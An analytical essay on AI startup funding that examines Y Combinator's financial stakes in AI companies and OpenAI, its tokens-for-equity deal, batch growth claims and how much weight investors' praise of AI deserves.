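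But a real opportunity can still be overpriced. According to PitchBook data in Dina's report on large rounds, AI startups' valuations before new money comes in are roughly double those of other startups at Series A, and 6.6 times as high from Series D onwards. An investor who pays twice as much per share needs about twice the chance of success, or successes twice as large, to earn the same expected return.

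This premium affects Y Combinator very differently, because the accelerator offers every startup the same deal. Suppose two startups are equally good and each raises $5 million at Series A, but investors value the AI startup at $40 million before the new money and the other at $20 million. A 7% stake in the AI startup falls to 6.2%, worth $2.8 million on paper, while the same stake in the other falls to 5.6%, worth $1.4 million. The accelerator paid $125,000 for each stake, so it gains from choosing the technology that later investors will pay more for, whether or not the higher price is justified.

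### Where most of the money goes

Small bets on hundreds of startups account for very little of the money now going into AI. Five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), a quarterly report by PitchBook and the American venture industry's trade association. American startups raised $267.2 billion in total that quarter, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026), so the five took 73% of it.

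The pattern was similar, though weaker, worldwide. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of data from the research firm CB Insights, puts venture funding for the first nine months of 2026 at $698.3 billion. AI companies received $495.5 billion, or 71%. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of all venture funding. Without those two, AI's share would have been 57%.

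AI accounts for a much smaller share of deals than of dollars. The $495.5 billion in AI funding went into about 8,200 of 23,500 deals, or 35%. AI funding was 2.8 times as high as a year earlier, and its share of all funding rose a great deal, but the number of AI deals fell by 21.4%, slightly faster than the number of all deals. If investors in general had been spreading small bets across AI, the number of AI deals should have risen.

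In the most recent quarter, the third of 2026, AI took 64% of venture funding worldwide, or $102 billion of $159 billion, according to Crunchbase figures in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). That share was 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier, but lower than in either of the two previous quarters. CB Insights has almost the same sum for AI, $103.3 billion, but counts $187.2 billion in total, which makes the share 55%. The shares differ because the two firms define venture funding differently, and CB Insights' total includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

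The largest investments are spreading across more companies, but most of the money still goes to a small share of deals. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more in the third quarter, up from 16 in the second and 14 in the first, and half of all the money went to companies less than five years old. CB Insights counted 299 rounds of at least $100 million that quarter, which took about 80% of the money. The remaining 6,600 or so deals shared $38 billion, an average of under $6 million each.

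Betting on many startups remains common among accelerators and seed funds, but it is much less typical of the market as a whole. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) estimated that the number of American startups raising money for the first time in 2025 was close to the record levels of 2021, even though a small number of deals received most of the money. An accelerator with 200 stakes relies on owning a little of whichever startup wins, whereas a late-stage fund that invests in OpenAI relies on having already identified the winner.

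A limited partner (LP) such as a pension fund might own part of a seed fund with 200 AI startups and part of a late-stage fund with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and regard the two as different kinds of investment. Many of the small startups pay OpenAI and Anthropic for the models their products run on. If the two companies cut their prices, the startups' gains could offset some of the LP's losses on the late-stage fund. But both funds would lose money at once if customers stopped wanting AI products.

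## How an accelerator's stakes bear on its enthusiasm for AI

Y Combinator has funded more than 1,400 AI startups, and its chief executive, Garry Tan, often says that AI is making startups grow faster than ever. Ignoring him because of Y Combinator's stakes in these startups would be a mistake if he is also passing on something true, and whether he is depends on why he praises AI.

### Four reasons to praise AI

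Critics usually point out that praise for AI raises the value of what an investor already owns. If excitement about AI makes the next investors pay twice as much for a startup, Y Combinator's 7% stake doubles on paper, even if the business later fails.

People who believe in AI are also more likely to invest in it. Suppose 100 people study AI startups and only the 20 most optimistic invest. Those 20 would praise AI even if they owned nothing. The other 80 invest elsewhere and seldom talk about AI, so the opinions the public hears are honest but come mostly from optimists.

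Investors may also know more than outsiders do. An accelerator sees its startups' sales during the programme, and if sales are rising quickly it has good grounds for enthusiasm.

Finally, praise attracts founders. Jen Kha, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), described this on the firm's podcast in September 2026, according to 董, in *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”*, a Chinese account of the conversation. She said that a firm that helps its companies do well earns a reputation for it, and new founders then want to join the winners. Y Combinator's *Meet the YC Winter 2024 Batch* explains the number of AI startups by saying that the accelerator backs the best founders and many of them are choosing AI. That may be true, but it is also flattering to AI founders who are considering applying.

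Tan has also given founders a reason to hurry. TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan on YC's first Spring batch* (2025), a summary of an interview with him, reports that applications from founders aged 18 to 22 had risen 110% in a year. It attributes the rise to a belief that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will soon lock in the dominant companies and leave no room for new ones. An accelerator can benefit from that belief even if it didn't start it.

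All four reasons can apply to the same person at the same time, but each would leave different traces.

| Reason for the praise | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| It raises the value of the investor's holdings | The praise starts after the investor buys, favours its own companies over equally good rivals, and fades after it sells |
| Believers become investors | The investor held the same opinion before owning anything, and keeps its shares when it could sell them at a good price |
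| The investor has private data | The praise comes with specific figures, later results bear it out, and it turns to criticism when the figures get worse |
| Praise attracts founders | The praise is loudest when applications are open, and the investor is more cautious in letters to its limited partners (LPs) |

Accelerators can rarely sell their shares early, so there is little chance to see whether their statements change after a sale. Comparing private documents with public statements would be a better test, but investors seldom release documents like Bessemer's 2024 memo on Anthropic, which warned that the firm could lose all its money. In practice, the easiest test is whether an investor's specific claims prove true.

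### Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI

Y Combinator also has a stake in OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies. According to John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, its offshoot YC Research provided OpenAI's first money in 2016, when Sam Altman was Y Combinator's president. Altman later left to run OpenAI full time. An unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors told Gruber that the stake was about 0.6%.

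A 0.6% stake in OpenAI was worth about $5.1 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation at the time. A 1% change in that valuation moves the stake's value by about $51 million, enough to pay for 102 of Y Combinator's standard $500,000 investments.

Gruber was complaining about an article in *The New Yorker* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on whether Altman can be trusted. It quoted Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, several times without mentioning that Y Combinator owned part of OpenAI. Gruber thinks readers should have known about the stake, though he doesn't think it makes Graham's opinion worthless. The critic Gary Marcus had made a similar point about Altman in December 2023. Altman had said he had no equity in OpenAI, but he owned part of Y Combinator, which owned part of OpenAI.

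Defenders of Y Combinator reply that each owner's share of the stake is small. Because Y Combinator invests other people's money, much of the $5.1 billion would go to limited partners and to many people with small shares. Gruber writes that Graham personally has billions at stake, but his source gave only the total. If one founder were entitled to a fiftieth of the stake, that share would be worth about $102 million and would gain or lose about $1 million with a 1% change in OpenAI's valuation.

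This reply weakens the claim that Graham had billions of dollars at stake in defending Altman. It doesn't answer the complaint about disclosure, since $102 million is still a lot of money and one sentence would have been enough to mention it.

Graham's remarks are also an odd example of an owner talking up his shares. As Gruber himself noticed, Graham said that Y Combinator hadn't fired Altman and hadn't wanted him to leave, but he didn't say that Altman was honest, as someone trying to protect a stake could easily have done. The case is therefore better evidence that journalists overlook investors' interests than that Graham's stake changed what he said.

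Y Combinator also has personal ties to the AI labs. Startups.RIP's *Where YC Founders Went Next* counted 70 Y Combinator founders, including Altman, who had gone to OpenAI by July 2026, and 35 who had gone to Anthropic. People tend to think well of companies where their friends work, which could affect their opinion of AI even if they own no shares.

### OpenAI's offer of tokens for equity

In May 2026, Sam Altman told the startups in Y Combinator's then-current batch that OpenAI would invest $2 million worth of tokens in each of them, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman makes ‘mic drop’ offer to every Y Combinator startup*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and OpenAI charges customers by the token. The batch had about 169 startups, so the offer came to about $338 million at OpenAI's list prices.

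Jared Friedman, a managing director at Y Combinator, told TechCrunch that OpenAI would invest through an uncapped safe. With no cap on the valuation, OpenAI's share depends on how investors value the startup at its next priced round. A $2 million investment buys 2% at a valuation of $100 million, 5% at $40 million and 10% at $20 million.

The offer gives OpenAI shares in a whole batch of young companies, whose founders build their products on its models instead of Anthropic's. TechCrunch adds that tokens keep getting cheaper to produce, so the shares could turn out to be a bargain. If a dollar's worth of tokens costs OpenAI 40 cents to produce, a 2% stake bought with tokens at a $100 million valuation would cost it $800,000, the same as paying cash at a $40 million valuation.

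Y Combinator benefits because its startups can keep their cash for other things, and it seems to give up nothing in return. Its basic 7% is calculated after all the safes convert to shares, so if OpenAI's safe converts with the others, OpenAI's stake comes out of the founders' and employees' holdings. Y Combinator's 0.6% stake in OpenAI matters much less here. If OpenAI eventually made $1 billion from its shares in the batch, Y Combinator's part of that would be $6 million.

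The tokens are worth $2 million to a founder only if the startup would have bought that many anyway. A startup that can use only $500,000 worth would be giving up $2 million in shares for $500,000 in value.

The best-known objection came from Jason Calacanis, an investor who runs a rival accelerator. He warned founders that OpenAI might study their startups and copy their ideas into its free product. TechCrunch replied that OpenAI could do this to any startup that pays for its models, and that owning shares gives it more reason to want the startup to succeed. Altman, a former head of Y Combinator who often speaks there, can also learn about each batch's ideas without any deal.

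*Don't Trust OpenAI, "This Is Your Final Warning"* (Liverance, 2026) reports that Calacanis repeated the warning on his own show a month later. By then it was part of a wider argument, prompted by SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor, that depending on one company's platform is dangerous. He may be right, but he competes with Y Combinator for founders, so his warnings deserve the same skepticism as Tan's praise.

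Other critics worried that founders would lose control and become tied to a single supplier, according to Konduparty in *The American Bazaar*. The greatest danger, according to TechCrunch, was that a startup would use up its tokens with little to show for them, after giving up shares it needed for employees and later investors.

The deal could also make some startups look healthier than they are. Suppose a startup sells a service for $100,000 a month that uses $120,000 worth of tokens. If it paid cash for the tokens, it would lose at least $20,000 a month. But $2 million of OpenAI's tokens would last almost 17 months, and in that time the startup could raise its next round on annual recurring revenue (ARR) of $1.2 million. An investor who asked only about ARR wouldn't learn that the tokens cost more than the service brings in.

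### What the batch growth figures measure

Tan's most specific claim is about how fast startups grow during the programme, and he has private data on it. In March 2025 he told CNBC that each batch of the previous nine months had grown by 10% a week as a whole, and that the growth didn't come from just one or two companies (Newsio, *Y Combinator startups are fastest growing, most profitable in fund history*, 2025). By June he was reporting 12% for the spring 2025 batch. The figure for winter 2026 was 14%, according to *YC’s Record Breaking W26 Demo Day Recap* (lobstercap), published in the newsletter of a fund that invests in Y Combinator startups.

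Over a 12-week programme, growth of 10% a week multiplies revenue by 3.1, and growth of 14% multiplies it by 4.8. These multiples are less impressive than they look because most of the startups begin with almost no revenue, and about 70% of the winter 2026 batch had none when they applied. A startup that goes from $2,000 a month to $9,600 over the programme has grown by 14% a week, and two new customers might account for the whole increase. Nobody could keep up that rate for long, because a year of it would multiply revenue by about 900.

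The number of startups with substantial revenue is therefore more informative. Fourteen of the roughly 200 startups in the winter 2026 batch, or 7%, reached $1 million in annual recurring revenue by Demo Day. AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers Behind the "Strongest Batch"* attributes the count to Tan and says the usual rate had been 2% to 3%.

One startup in the batch had ARR of $27 million, about two thirds of the group's total if the other 13 had only a little more than $1 million each. *Y Combinator Winter 2026 Cohort*, an unofficial list, identifies the startup as Pocket, which makes an AI note-taking device and had shipped more than 30,000 of them in five months. A customer buys a device once, so some of Pocket's ARR may be one-off sales scaled up to a year.

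Valuations rose along with revenue. Lobstercap reports that the standard round for a winter 2026 startup was $4 million at a $40 million post-money valuation, twice the valuation of three years earlier. About ten startups raised money at $100 million. At $40 million, Y Combinator's 7% is worth $2.8 million on paper, up from $1.4 million at the earlier valuation. If all of the roughly 174 AI-first startups in the batch had raised money on the standard terms, those stakes would be worth about $487 million, less than a tenth of the reported OpenAI stake.

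Lobstercap defends the higher prices by arguing that startups now create value faster. It benefits from higher prices because it already owns shares in older startups, but it has an interest in lower prices because it still has to buy shares in new ones. It also admits that it now has to be wrong less often.

### A test using valuations

If AI makes startups grow faster, they should also be worth more a year or two later. In *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly*, Xodarap (2025) looked for this effect and didn't find it. Xodarap, who posted the analysis under that pseudonym on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, was considering founding a company and wanted to know whether AI had shortened the time to an exit.

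Xodarap had an AI model search the web for the value of every Y Combinator company one and two years after its batch. Xodarap then adjusted the figures for inflation, spot-checked them, and verified those for the most valuable companies by hand. Xodarap used batches from 2023 onwards, after the launch of ChatGPT, as a proxy for companies that use generative AI.

| | One year after the batch | Two years after the batch |
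|---|---|---|
| Share of companies with data that were from 2023 or later | 34% | 16% |
| Number of these among the 20 most valuable | 1 (Legora) | 1 (Tennr) |
| Average valuation, batches before 2023 | $13.3 million | $46.1 million |
| Average valuation, batches from 2023 | $7.9 million | $13.3 million |

If newer startups did as well as older ones, about seven of the top 20 after one year should have been new, and about three of the top 20 after two years. The two-year list would include one or none by chance about 15% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a difference. For the one-year list, that chance is only about 0.3%. These estimates treat each place on a list as a separate draw, which makes the result look a little stronger than it is.

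Half of the startups on the two-year list come from batches between 2019 and 2021, and many of these older companies had the non-technological advantage of raising money at or near the peak of the 2021 boom. Xodarap also mentions high interest rates, and warns that Y Combinator's startups may have got worse relative to others. Most of the best-known AI startups, such as Cursor, never went through the programme.

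The data also contain errors. The one-year list values Heroku, from the winter 2008 batch, at $313.7 million. That looks like the $212 million Salesforce agreed to pay in late 2010, adjusted for inflation, so the search probably assigned a price from nearly three years after the batch to the first year. The averages are also hard to reconcile with Lobstercap's report. Lobstercap says startups in the winter 2023 batch typically raised money at a $20 million valuation, while Xodarap values newer startups at an average of $7.9 million a year after their batch. Xodarap advises readers to trust the top-20 lists more than the averages.

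Even if the result is right, it may not contradict Tan. A commenter on the post suggested that AI lets startups reach revenue sooner but protects them less from competitors, who can copy a product just as quickly. Investors would then pay less for each dollar of revenue. In data from the payments company Stripe, which Xodarap also discusses, AI companies grow their revenue unusually fast. a16z's *The State of Markets* (2026) puts their growth at 2.5 times that of traditional software companies, although a16z owns shares in many of them.

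The analysis is also more than a year old, and its newest startups built their products on much weaker models than those of late 2026. The winter 2026 batch's revenue and entry prices suggest that something has changed since, but those figures are from Demo Day, and the one-year valuations needed for a fair comparison won't exist until 2027. If few of the batch's startups are among the most valuable by then, the growth figures will have been a poor guide to lasting value.

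### Startups that buy from each other

Some of the revenue may come from other startups. Aram Verdiyan, a partner at Accolade Partners, which invests in venture funds including a16z's, described a familiar case on the September podcast. A startup leaves an accelerator claiming that its ARR went from zero to $5 million in a month. It has multiplied one month's sales by 12, the startups have been selling to one another, and no customer has had to renew yet. He guessed that perhaps one in nine such companies really has ARR in the millions.

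Suppose five startups each sell a product to the other four for $10,000 a month. Each takes in and pays out $40,000 a month, so nobody's bank balance changes, and no money comes in from outside the group. Yet each reports annual recurring revenue (ARR) of $480,000, and the five together report $2.4 million. An investor who pays 50 times ARR would value each startup at $24 million, and an accelerator that owns 7% of each would hold stakes worth $8.4 million on paper.

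Selling to other startups often makes sense because they are easy to reach, willing to try new products, and quick to complain when something breaks. Cardinal, a startup in the winter 2026 batch that makes software for finding sales leads, had more than 40 Y Combinator companies as paying customers, according to the unofficial list. Those customers probably want the product, but most of them are spending investors' money, and if that funding becomes scarce they will all cut back at about the same time.

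An investor can tell the two situations apart by asking how much revenue comes from customers outside the accelerator and how many customers renew after a year. Verdiyan's doubts carry some weight because he generally favors investing in AI, and argued in the same conversation that it should be at the core of an institution's investments.

### How far praise should change your mind

Suppose there is an even chance that the current AI startups will last, meaning that most of them will still have growing, profitable businesses in ten years. An investor who owns many of them would praise them 95% of the time if they are going to last, and 80% of the time if they aren't. The investor praises them. The chance that they will last is now

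0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

Suppose an investor would praise AI startups 95% of the time if they were going to last and 80% of the time if they weren't. Hearing the praise should then raise a listener's estimate that they will last from 50% to only about 54%. The 80% is high because the investor owns shares and wants founders to apply, whether or not the startups last. The extra 15 points come from the investor's private data. An investor with the same incentives but no data would praise the startups equally often in both cases, so listeners should learn nothing from the praise.

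Other things the investor might do would be much more informative. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| What the investor does | Chance if the startups will last | Chance if they won't | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises AI startups | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Stops praising them | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Turns down a good offer for its shares | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Publishes high renewal rates after a year | 50% | 10% | 83% |

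Owners nearly always praise what they own, so a listener should change their mind far more when an owner stops than when one continues. Turning down an offer is also better evidence than talking, though a fund that is far behind may refuse a fair offer because its managers would rather gamble.

Praise from more investors is stronger evidence only if they have separate reasons for it. If five investors praised AI startups after each studying different companies, the chance would rise from 50% to about 70%, but if all five were repeating Tan's figure of 14% a week, it would rise only to 54%, the same as with one investor.

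Investors also try to influence AI law. In his 15 February newsletter, Evans (2026), a technology analyst who worked at a16z from 2014 to 2019, pointed to a Bloomberg article on the firm's ties to the Trump administration and its influence on AI and crypto policy. The firm's two founders cited those policies as their concern when they endorsed Trump. Evans mostly agrees with the founders' views on AI and crypto.

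Lobbying takes more effort than praise, but it is no better evidence of whether an investor is motivated by belief in AI or by financial interest. A law that makes AI products easier to sell raises the value of a16z's shares in AI companies, whether or not those companies last, and an investor who sincerely thought AI would do great good would support the same law. Support for a rule that would cost the firm's own companies money would be better evidence of belief.

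### Where interested people forecast well

People with a financial interest in AI have recently been right more often than those without one. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were generally slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

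Some AI forecasts were far too conservative. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

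AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions, gives a less flattering count. By August, only one of the five predictions that had come due was correct. The four misses included one each from Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Differences in method help explain the gap between this count and Todd's result. The Ledger marks a prediction as right or wrong on its date, so one that comes true six months late is a miss, while Todd considers how far off it was. The Ledger also covers the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

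Company leaders may have forecast well because they could see their own unreleased models, in which case their praise was based on private data. But people without an AI company to promote also forecast well by expecting very fast progress. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought extreme. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. It was too cautious on revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would bring in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion.

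The record of the forecasts Todd scored is a good reason not to dismiss claims about what AI will be able to do just because the speaker profits from AI. It is much weaker evidence about accelerators, because Tan and other startup investors mostly make claims about the companies they fund. The forecasts covered benchmarks, mathematics and the revenue of the largest labs, not whether a startup with two founders will make a profit.

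Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI keeps improving quickly, and that a typical AI startup has a 40% chance of lasting if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The startup's overall chance is then 38%. Someone who became certain of fast progress would raise that estimate to only 40%, because investors already expected the progress and most of the doubt is about the startup.

Fast AI progress can even hurt startups. If the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic can do what a startup's product does, customers may stop paying for it. Startups also pay the labs for the models they use, so part of the $100 billion that the forecasters underestimated is startups' spending.
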